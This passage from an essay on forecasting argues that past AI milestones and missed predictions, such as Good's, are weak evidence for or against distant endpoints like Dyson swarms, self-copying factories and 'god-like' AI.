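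The milestones that AI has passed so far are mostly evidence that more computing power, more data and better methods produce better problem-solvers. None of them shows that a factory can copy itself on Mercury or that a probe can survive billions of years of dust. Reaching nearer milestones also can't make an AI that is "god-like" in the absolute sense more plausible, because correct forecasts can't overturn Turing's proof.

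Missed dates are equally weak evidence against the endpoints. Good's error doesn't make a Dyson swarm any harder to build, and a delay of a few centuries hardly matters to a project that would take 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. An early forecast tests a distant one only if both follow from the same theory, as Tipler's forecasts of the Higgs boson's mass and the Omega Point did.
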